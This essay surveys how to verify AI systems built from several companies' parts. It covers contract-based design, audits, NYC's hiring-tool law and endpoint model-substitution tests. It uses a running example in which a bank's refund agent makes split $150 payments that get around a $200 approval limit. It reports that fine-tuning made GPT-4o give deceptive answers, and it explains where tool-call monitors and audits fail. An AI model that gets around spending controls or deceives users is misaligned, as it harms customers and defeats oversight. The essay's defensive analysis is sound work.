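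A clearer division of work is the easiest option to adopt, but it does little about harms that fall outside every party's share, as with the refund rule. Stronger interfaces would help the bank more. Widder and Nafus's study is small. They recruited partly through their own contacts, finished the interviews by 2022, and asked about ethics in general, not about testing. The study is good evidence of how engineers reason about their responsibilities, but it doesn't measure how often checks are missed as a result.

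### What an assume-guarantee contract is

Engineers who build cars and aircraft from suppliers' parts use a precise version of a stronger interface, called an assume-guarantee contract. It is a specification, though companies can attach it to a legal contract. The assumptions, A, are what a component needs from everything around it, and the guarantee, G, is what the component does if those needs are met. A pump might assume a supply of 11 to 14 volts and guarantee five liters a minute. If the supply drops to nine volts and the pump stops, its maker has still kept the contract.

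The mathematics is short. Let M be the set of all behaviors that the component allows, and E the set that its surroundings allow. Once someone connects them, only behaviors in both sets can happen, which is the set E ∩ M. The supplier and the customer then have one condition each:

- The supplier makes sure that A ∩ M ⊆ G. Whenever the assumptions hold, the component delivers the guarantee.
- The customer makes sure that E ⊆ A. The surroundings never break the assumptions.

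Therefore E ∩ M ⊆ A ∩ M ⊆ G, so the guarantee holds in the assembled system. It holds even if the supplier doesn't know who the customer is and the customer can't see inside the component. This is as strong an argument as the view could have, because each party verifies only what it controls and the result for the whole follows by logic.

This argument has a loophole if E and M have no behavior in common, because the combined system then can't do anything and the guarantee holds trivially. Westman and Nyberg (2017), in *Conditions of contracts for separating responsibilities in heterogeneous systems*, close the loophole by adding one condition for each side. The supplier must also ensure that A ∩ G ⊆ M, so the component allows every behavior that fits both the assumptions and the guarantee. The customer must also ensure that E ∩ G isn't empty, so the surroundings allow at least one behavior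 that satisfies the guarantee. The two sides can then work in isolation, sharing only the contract and a list of the component's connections.

When several suppliers build a system, each part's surroundings are mostly the other parts. Each assumption about those surroundings must then follow from another part's guarantee or from a checked fact about the outside world. Engineers say that the guarantee "discharges" the assumption. If nothing discharges an assumption, the system can fail even though every supplier has met its guarantees.

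*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) attributes much of the benefit of contracts to having to write assumptions down. Designers make many assumptions about other people's parts without noticing, and a contract assigns each one to somebody. The paper traces a good deal of expensive rework between manufacturers and suppliers to incomplete descriptions of the conditions in which a part will operate. These problems tend to surface late. In survey figures from 2008 reproduced in the paper, the car industry reported delays for 63% of tasks in system integration, testing and verification, against about 30% for system architecture and design.

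### The refund rule as two contracts

In the bank example, one team at the software firm might have built the agent and another the refund tool. Each team could honestly have written the following contract.

| Part | What its team assumes | What its team guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The tool rejects any payment that would break the refund rule. | The agent makes every refund through the tool. |
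| Refund tool | The agent asks for approval whenever a claim exceeds $200. | The tool makes no single payment above $200 without approval. |

The bank wants a guarantee that no claim gets more than $200 in total without approval. The agent team relies on the tool to enforce this, but the tool checks each payment separately and would allow three $150 payments on one claim. The tool team relies on the agent to ask for approval, but the agent team has promised only to use the tool. So neither team guarantees what the other assumes. Someone could have found this gap in March by comparing the two contracts, without running the agent.

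The natural fix is for the tool to keep a running total for each claim and reject any payment that would take the total above $200 without approval. This satisfies the agent team's assumption, and the tool no longer relies on the agent's judgment about when to ask for approval. The fix adds a new assumption, that every payment carries the right claim number, because an agent that could open three claims for one charge could get around the limit. The bank's ledger software could guarantee this by issuing one number per charge. The remaining assumption is narrower than the original and concerns ordinary software instead of a language model.

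*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) introduces ContrAgent, a program that enforces such contracts on AI agents, and includes a refund policy among its examples. ContrAgent monitors an agent's tool calls. Its contracts combine simple tests, such as whether the agent has called a certain tool or whether an amount is below a limit, with conditions about the order of events. ContrAgent can block a call before it takes effect or grade the log of a finished session. It also distinguishes a broken guarantee from a broken assumption, so people know whether to look at the agent or at its surroundings.

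On four benchmarks, ContrAgent did about as well as checks that use a second language model or a trained classifier, and was far faster per call. Unlike a language model acting as judge, it always gives the same verdict on the same log. But it can only check what passes between the agent and its tools, and its counters cover only one session. A customer who got $150 on Monday and another $150 on Tuesday would escape a limit on the session's total, unless someone loaded Monday's payment into Tuesday's session. Xiao and colleagues describe their work as a first step toward composing the contracts of several agents, which is what a chain of suppliers would need most.

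### How carmakers divide the work

The car industry has more experience with this problem than anyone in AI. A chip maker sells to a firm that builds brake controllers, and that firm sells to a carmaker. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, applies to all of them. Westman and Nyberg note that the standard requires engineers to define hazards by what someone could observe in the vehicle as a whole. A faulty chip is a hazard because of what it makes the car do, so its maker can't describe the hazard without some idea of the car.

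When a supplier develops a part for a particular customer, the two companies sign a development interface agreement. It sets out who is in charge of safety at each company, who carries out each analysis and test, and which documents they will exchange. Frese, Hatebur and colleagues (2018), from Ford, an engineering firm and a university, discuss the agreement together with the assessment of the supplier's own safety work.

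Often, though, the supplier has no particular customer yet. A chip maker may design one chip for many future cars. ISO 26262 allows for this with the "safety element out of context", a part developed for an assumed car. *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), by the certification company Intertek, lists what the maker has to document. The list includes assumptions of use, such as time limits and the safety mechanisms provided by the rest of the vehicle, and assumptions about the environment, such as electrical characteristics and communication protocols. The maker derives safety requirements from assumed hazards, validates the part under the assumed conditions, and then writes a safety manual explaining how the carmaker must integrate, configure and test it.

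The carmaker has to compare those assumptions with the real car. Suppose the chip maker assumed that the car would reach a safe state within 50 milliseconds of a fault signal, and the carmaker finds that its controller takes 80. Both companies may have tested their own work properly. Because the manual gives the assumed time, they can find the mismatch by comparing the two figures, and one of them can change its design.

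Dividing the work this way is difficult. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes the distribution of safety work along the supply chain as one of the challenges in applying the standard. In a conference program published by IQPC, the engineer Martin Oberkönig observes that suppliers sometimes keep the scope of an element fuzzy for flexibility. The integrator then has to work out which of one element's assumptions another element already discharges and what remains to be done, which in practice takes skilled people a lot of time.

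An AI model is a lot like a safety element out of context, since the lab trains it without knowing about the bank. The lab could publish the assumptions behind its tests, such as how long the conversations were and how the tools reported a rejected request. The lab could not list these assumptions as completely as a chip maker lists voltages, because customers can say anything to an agent. A host can also alter a model in service, whereas a chip stays the same after the carmaker buys it.

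In the car industry, each party checks its own part, but a carmaker always collects the safety manuals and tests the vehicle. The industry's practice is therefore better evidence for a mixture of this view and the previous one than for this view alone.

### Parts that pass and systems that fail

By the logic of contracts, the guarantee for a system follows if every part meets its contract and something ensures that every assumption holds. The objection that safe parts can make an unsafe whole is consistent with this logic. But these conditions are hard to meet in AI systems, and there are several kinds of evidence for this.

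Some components don't stay separate once combined. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares modular components to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when connected, and AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. Its main example is fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own data. This produces a new model in which the developer's contribution is hard to separate from the integrator's. The developer's safety tests covered the original model, which is no longer in the product.

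Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with nearly any harmful request after being fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sets also weakened its safety training, though less, and this finding is more relevant to honest integrators. In 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues, reported that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user, began giving harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. An integrator that tested only the model's coding would have missed this. These models are now old, so the exact results may not apply to current ones, but they show that a developer's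 safety test can stop being valid after a customer changes the model.

Hopkins and colleagues used proofs and experiments to study two other ways in which properties fail to carry over. First, they found that explanations of an AI system's decisions become less faithful as the supply chain gets longer and wider. A hiring product might read a scanned CV, extract the text, predict the candidate's quality and make a recommendation, using a different company's component for each step. An explanation requirement that works for one model may not work for that chain. Second, upstream models that satisfied certain definitions of fairness changed the trade-off between performance and fairness for downstream companies, even when a downstream company used a different definition. So a property that a supplier has checked and a customer welcomes can still affect what the customer's product can do.

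Other failures come from dependencies that nobody has written down. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) calls these undeclared behavioral couplings. Suppose the bank's agent looks up the refund policy by searching a collection of documents. An embedding model has turned each document into a list of numbers, and the agent finds relevant passages by turning the customer's question into numbers in the same way. If someone upgrades the embedding model without rebuilding the collection, the two sets of numbers no longer match. Nothing crashes, but the search may return the wrong passages. With ordinary software, an installation program can refuse to combine incompatible versions. Cesarano and Monperrus find that no such program tracks these couplings.

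To show the scale of the problem, Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that companies use in real AI systems. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which bring in 11,508 software packages, and the whole collection contains about 392 million lines of code. These figures measure how much there is to keep track of. It would be more useful here to know how many undeclared couplings the collection contains and how often one causes a failure, but they didn't count either.

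A model that writes safe text may also be less safe when it acts as an agent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of 16 agents on which none scored above 60% for safety. The agents scored 68.4% on the safety of what they wrote and only 30.4% on the safety of what they did. Bensalem and colleagues accept that these failures have no single cause. Still, a developer that tested only the model's text would have greatly overestimated the safety of the agents that people built with it.

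Finally, AI parts rarely come with guarantees that always hold, so Bensalem and colleagues use contracts that hold with some probability. If each of n parts meets its guarantee with probability pᵢ, the probability that all of them do is at least 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ). For five parts at 99% each, that is 95%. In a year with 10,000 claims above $200, the bank could then expect up to 500 in which at least one part failed. Knowing how the failures are related would allow a tighter bound, but Bensalem and colleagues list estimating such probabilities from real logs as an open problem. They also list changes to the system after deployment and systems of several agents as open problems.

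Systems of several agents look especially hard to verify part by part. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and verifying agents, nobody has a general method for deriving the behavior of an arbitrary group of agents from checks on its members. Agents can confuse their roles, trust one another too readily, pass on errors or collude, and none of these failures is a property of a single agent.

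### Testing again after every change

Defenders of this view can reply that most of these failures come from incomplete contracts. If each party had recorded its assumptions, and somebody had repeated the relevant tests whenever a part changed, both the refund problem and the mismatched search would have been discovered.

McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) describe how to organize this in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*. They work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial systems. Their method uses assurance cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system has some property. They propose a separate argument for each part and for each link between parts. The argument for a link shows that one part's guarantee satisfies another's assumption. If someone replaces a part, only the new part and its links need new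 arguments.

In the bank example, the software firm should have written down its assumption that the model would keep reacting to a rejected payment as it did in March. The cloud company couldn't guarantee this, since it had never heard of the refund rule. But it could guarantee two weeks' notice of any change to its serving software, and the software firm could commit to repeating its test within that time. This seems to be the most practical form of the view for AI systems, because contracts can require notice and retesting even where no supplier can guarantee a behavior.

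The tests themselves need not cost much. To show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the software firm would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure, instead of the 500 it ran in March. If each of the five ingredients goes through three versions in a year, there are ten changes to test, which would take 300,000 conversations. At an assumed ten cents each, these would cost $30,000 a year. A bank could easily afford this for a rule it cares about, but a small software firm with 50 customers, each with its own rules, might not be able to.

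Staff time probably costs more. Someone has to write the test cases, judge doubtful results and update the list of assumptions. In Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, a representative of the car-component industry estimates that the safety process adds 30–40% to overall effort. He calls the documentation a drain on resources, but says the effect on cost is less drastic than one might expect. This is one person's estimate for hardware, and it may not apply to AI, where the parts change more often.

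Careful firms also take on a risk that others avoid. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that barely monitors its AI can plausibly claim ignorance when something goes wrong, while one that monitors it closely loses that excuse and has to act on what it finds. A written list of assumptions has the same effect. If the software firm records that it hasn't tested the agent with the current serving software, the bank's lawyers can use that record against it. The firm will be tempted to keep the list short unless the bank insists on seeing it before signing, and the bank can only tell that something is missing if it already understands the system fairly well.

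## The view that outside auditors should do the verifying

An outside auditor could read a supplier's list of untested assumptions on behalf of a customer such as a bank. The auditor should have the expertise that the customer lacks, and should lose nothing by reporting a gap. It can also examine confidential material that no supplier would show to all its customers, and publish only its conclusions. Investors already rely on a similar arrangement for company accounts.

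### Graded audits of the largest developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the fullest case for doing the same with AI. They observe that AI developers face less rigorous outside scrutiny than food suppliers or makers of consumer products. More public disclosure wouldn't be enough, they argue, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given its record in other industries.

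Supporters of this view want private auditors to do most of the verifying, because few governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the models. Governments would set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. The proposal applies to "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, showing how far readers can rely on it.

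| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Access to several versions of one system through its endpoint, plus some internal information about it | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
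| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections at short notice, several independent audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if investment began soon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits.

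The levels are useful because "audited" can mean very different things. A level 1 auditor might truthfully report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but would have mostly accepted the company's statements without checking them. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the model under examination is the one customers get.

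### Which bills have passed

On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent party to audit their compliance every year. The act includes rules on the auditor's independence, experience and access to materials, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Developers must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it comes into force in two stages, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

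Other legislators have focused on who may do the auditing. Their bills use the term "independent verification organization" for an outside body that a government has approved to assess AI systems.

- **California.** In September 2026 the governor signed two bills. CIO Dive reports that one establishes how verification organizations can assess AI models and systems for compliance with state law, and that the other creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* gives the purpose of the first bill as finding out independently whether safeguards perform as intended.
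- **Virginia.** The law that the governor signed in April 2026 only orders a study of whether such organizations would be feasible, as Tech Jacks Solutions' *Virginia Becomes First State to Legislate Toward Independent AI Safety Verification* makes clear.
- **Connecticut.** The state's House voted 131 to 17 for a bill that would let a state department approve up to five organizations to verify models before deployment. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the bill then went to the governor for signature.
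- **Congress.** Two members, one from each party, have released a discussion draft under which the federal government would license verification organizations and oversee them. Large developers would have to hire one, DLA Piper explains.

By late 2026 a few governments had begun to build a profession of AI auditors, and one state had ordered developers to use them. These measures cover only developers and auditors. An auditor in Illinois could give a clean report to a developer that had complied with the whole act while the developer's model was splitting refunds at a bank.

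### Auditing a model, a company or a running product

An audit can cover a model, an organization or a running system, and each requires different access. To test a model, an auditor needs to send it many questions, preferably with the safety filters both on and off. Stronger conclusions may require access to the weights, or permission to retrain the model to see what it could be made to do. To assess an organization, the auditor needs decision records, incident reports and interviews with staff to see whether people follow the written policies.

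To check a running system, the auditor needs the configuration that customers use and a way to learn when it changes. To check the refund rule, the auditor would also need the bank's ledger and approval log, which even a cooperative AI lab can't provide.

Brundage and colleagues explain that an audit can accurately describe the part of a system it examined and still mislead people about the risk of the whole system. They call this an abstraction error. One cause is configuration drift, in which a company keeps the same model but relaxes a filter or sends some users' requests to another model. Another is combining individually safe components in an unsafe way.

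Both causes are stronger when another company builds the product later. An auditor who examines a model in January can't test instructions that a software firm writes in March, or serving software that a host installs in July. The audit can still help the software firm choose a model, and it may reveal a dangerous ability that every product built on the model would share. But it gives almost no evidence about a rule written after the audit.

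As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each conclusion, such as the model version and safety settings, and withdrawing or downgrading the conclusion when a condition no longer holds. Auditors would review slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, return after major releases or incidents, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. The bank's certificate would then have read "the agent passed in March on this serving software" instead of "the agent passed in March". It would have lapsed in July if somebody had told the auditor about the change.

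The proposal's main unit of analysis is the company, meaning the frontier developer. This is sensible because a developer may run internal models that are riskier than its public product. But even a level 4 audit, which could establish that the AI lab had hidden nothing, would not cover the software firm's refund tool. Someone would have to commission a separate audit of the bank's product to check the refund rule.

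### Independence against knowledge

Thompson ties his two requirements for overseers, independence and knowledge, to his test for individual blame. An overseer who acted under pressure or in ignorance would have an excuse when the oversight failed.

The two requirements conflict. Overseers need to know about patterns that have not yet caused trouble but probably will. People mostly learn about these from long experience inside an organization, and they learn still more from friends there who confide in them. Thompson writes, "Knowing more may require depending more." He treats this as one of the main challenges for his proposal and doesn't claim to have a general solution.

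Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time at organizations that specialize in evaluating frontier models. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Developers submit to evaluation voluntarily, so an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing finding may worry about losing access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical work led by someone else.

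These rules matter more at the higher levels. A level 3 auditor spends years with one company, reads its internal messages about safety and follows major decisions as they happen. Through this work, the auditor learns which documents to distrust but can also form the friendships that Thompson describes. Brundage and colleagues therefore want several auditors at this level, funding from outside the audited company, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports.

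Funding is a problem at the lower levels too. Evaluators now depend on philanthropy and payments from developers. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees is often considered a threat to the auditor's independence. With so few frontier developers, one client could easily exceed that share of an AI auditor's fees. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or business customers could pay instead. Insurers look promising, since they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these options, because there is little evidence about how well they work.

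Whoever pays for an audit can usually also define its scope. Developers and evaluators currently negotiate confidential contracts one at a time, and the developer can influence what the evaluator tests, when it tests and what it publishes. The bank's auditor was similarly limited by a contract that covered only documents. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and widen the scope when they find something worrying. Auditors would report whatever they had excluded or couldn't see, and would draw an unfavorable conclusion if the company refused access without a good reason.

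### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has required AI audits since July 2023, when Local Law 144 took effect. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year to examine it for bias by race and sex. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates.

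The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

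The employer has to commission the audit, even though a vendor usually built the tool and still runs it. *Auditing Work* (2024) explains this choice by the city's limited jurisdiction, since many vendors are based elsewhere. The paper draws on interviews with 16 people involved in the audits, who described great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

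Each employer also decides for itself whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. So if two employers use the same software differently, only one of them may need an audit. According to *Auditing Work*, industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

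The first large check of compliance came a few months after the law took effect. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

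Those numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit uses no such tool, decided that its tool was exempt, or ignored the law. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. The sample leaned toward companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

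### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every published audit they could find up to early November 2024. The team, from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, found 116 audits in 44 reports after hundreds of hours of searching. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had posted one.

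The audit reports were often weak evidence about the employers that posted them. An employer may use an audit that pools data from several of the tool's customers, which may include little or none of its own. Auditors may also use test data if there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit couldn't show how the tool treats people.

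Missing information about applicants was a more widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible effect. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x further applicants have no recorded group. If all x might belong to this group, its true selection rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

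Suppose the example with 100 men and 100 women also included 20 applicants whose sex was not recorded. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 40/120 and its ratio to the men's rate would be 0.67. If all 20 women advanced instead, the women's rate would be 60/120 and the ratio 1.0. So a reported ratio of exactly 0.8 is consistent with either a serious disparity or none.

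In this worst case, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%. Even without adjustment, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Some companies still advertised their audits as proof of fairness, including a vendor that said its audit ensured that no bias influenced its screening.

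### The city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer.

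The department had also looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, involving issues such as audit quality and auditor independence. Because both reviews covered only companies that had already published something, they could not show how many employers should have commissioned an audit and didn't.

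The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had forced it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to bring in the city's technology office and to ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate, but it declined to create a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, expect enforcement to become more structured.

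In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* warned businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in all areas, under a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission and with more money and staff. This weakens the department's excuse about resources, but employers can still decide that their own tools are exempt.

### Bad law or bad idea?

This record counts less against auditing to the extent that a better law would have prevented the failures. Several clearly came from the law's design. The city let employers decide whether the law covered them, allowed them to rely on other companies' data, set no limit on acceptable results and created no central register of audits. An employer whose audit went badly had a further reason not to publish, because the figures could help someone sue it under federal discrimination law. A legislature could change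 all of this and still use auditors.

A better law probably wouldn't fix some other failures. An auditor can't calculate selection rates by race for applicants whose race nobody recorded. A yearly audit goes out of date when the vendor updates the tool. Hiring usually involves several tools and several people, so an accurate audit of one tool may reveal little about who gets the job.

Auditors' trouble getting access has two causes. One is a defect in New York's law, which gave them no right to a vendor's data. The other is that responsibility for the audit has to fall on someone, and no one party has all the necessary information. New York chose the employer, which knows how it uses the tool but often can't see inside it. Illinois has chosen the developer, which can see inside the model but doesn't know what each customer does with it, and neither state requires anyone to audit the model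 and its use together.

Local Law 144 is therefore better evidence against weak mandates than against auditing itself. It isn't evidence for auditing either. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or made it harder to see.

### What the advocates would change

Supporters of auditing have answers to much of this. They would use standard contracts and criteria for every company, so that clients no longer set the scope of their own audits. For laws like New York's, Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit each audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. This would stop employers from quietly replacing an unflattering report, but the agency would still need its own way to find employers that use a tool and submit nothing.

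Supporters of outside auditing would address the problem of access by giving auditors a right to see systems and records directly, under strict confidentiality. Financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies already work this way, some of them in sealed data rooms or on devices the company controls. The Illinois act gives auditors of large developers access to the materials they need, so it will be an early test of whether developers accept this access.

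The third proposal is a regulator for the auditors. Brundage and colleagues model it on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. An AI version would set standards, inspect completed audits and withdraw accreditation from careless firms. The Comptroller's review gives this idea some support, since a second reader with better procedures found many more possible problems in the same 32 companies' audits. But Brundage and colleagues admit that even after the post-Enron reforms, financial auditing struggles with conflicts of interest and with auditors who follow procedure but miss the larger problem.

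For the bank, all three reforms would have to cover more than the AI lab. The required scope would have to include the refund rule, and the right of access would have to include the cloud company, which is not the auditor's client and may serve thousands of other products. An inspector reading the auditor's file would have to ask why nobody had compared the ledger with the approval log.

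## The view that technical tests should replace trust between companies

Supporters of technical testing think it could replace much of the trust between companies. An auditor needs permission to look inside a cloud company, but any customer can send questions to an endpoint and study the replies. If anyone can test whether an endpoint serves the model that the developer evaluated, a customer doesn't have to take the host's word for it or wait for an auditor. Some of these tests work even if the host doesn't know about them. In the bank example, the software firm might have found out in July that the model behind its agent had started to behave differently, even though the cloud company had announced nothing.

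### Model Equality Testing

A simple comparison of replies doesn't work, because the serving software picks each next piece of text partly at random. The same model will often answer the same question in two different ways. A tester therefore has to compare the whole range of replies that two systems give. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test with a known error rate. It works as follows:

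1. The tester chooses some prompts, ideally from the task that the customer cares about. In the main experiments, the model had to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia in five languages.
2. The tester collects replies from a reference, such as the published weights running on a trusted computer, and the same number from the endpoint. Ten replies per prompt would make 250 from each.
3. A string kernel, which is a formula for the similarity of two texts, scores pairs of replies to the same prompt. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which both replies have the same piece of text.
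4. The tester calculates D = (average similarity within the reference's replies) + (average similarity within the endpoint's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).
5. The tester mixes up the two sets at random many times and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 5% of these shuffled values are as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the endpoint differs from the reference.

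If both sets come from the same model, all three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. If replies score 0.40 on average within each set but only 0.31 between the sets, D is 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.62, or 0.18. The shuffling shows whether a value that large could easily arise by chance. An endpoint that does serve the reference model will still fail about 5% of the time. The tester can choose a lower rate, but the test will then miss more real differences.

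Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Some had weights stored at lower precision, and others had a hidden statistical watermark in their text. With ten replies per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing full precision from half precision, a small change that most people accept. More often than not, it also detected fine-tuning after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

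They then tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the published weights at both full and half precision, and they used a stricter error rate of 1%. Even so, 11 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test and Amazon's failed many, while Azure's, Deepinfra's and Together's passed them all. Liang co-founded Together, though the paper states that nobody shared the results with any host before publication. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimizations that could change a model's replies.

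These models and endpoints are now out of date, so the count of 11 doesn't describe current endpoints. Gao and colleagues did show that well-known companies could serve something measurably different from the model they named, and that outsiders could detect this for less than a dollar per test. The 11 endpoints weren't necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, where the researchers could check the answers, larger differences in text were only moderately correlated with larger differences in accuracy (R² = 0.39).

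The reference can also be the same endpoint at an earlier date. The software firm could have saved a few hundred replies in March, including some from long conversations in which the tool rejected a payment, and compared new replies with them every day. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a daily test would raise three or four false alarms a year, which is tolerable if each only prompts a repeat of the refund test. The daily test might still have missed the change in July, because the model reacted only slightly differently and only in certain conversations.

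### Resellers and the models they claim to sell

Llama's weights are public, so a tester could run them. Customers of proprietary models can't do this, and some buy from resellers with no recognized connection to the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access in every country, and their prices are high for students and small research groups. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the "shadow APIs" that serve these customers in *Real Money, Fake Models*. A shadow API sells access to a proprietary model through the reseller's own account, gets around the developer's regional restrictions, and doesn't document where its replies come from.

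Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, and peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models at each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints.

They identified the models with a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap, which sends an endpoint a set of specially written questions and finds the known model whose replies are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model being sold. At three more, the match was right but the replies were unusually far from the official ones. One service charged 9% more than the official price for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but its replies matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small model anyone can download. Another sold Gemini 2.0 Flash at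 about seven times the official price, and its replies matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

To check how reliable these results were, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three honest and three dishonest. The fingerprint wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed dishonest ones 5% of the time. Model Equality Testing had a similar false-alarm rate, 4.67%, but missed dishonest endpoints 18.67% of the time. At a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 real endpoints would be expected to fail by chance, so false alarms probably don't explain the 11 failures. But six endpoints is a small sample, and real services may cause errors that the test endpoints did not.

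Zhang and colleagues distinguish different behavior from evidence of substitution. A lower score or a slower reply shows that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official service, but either can have many causes. They call a result consistent with substitution only if the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they treat even this as support, not proof. When a service sells one model and the fingerprint matches another, they call it a "deceptive model claim", without claiming to know what the operator intended.

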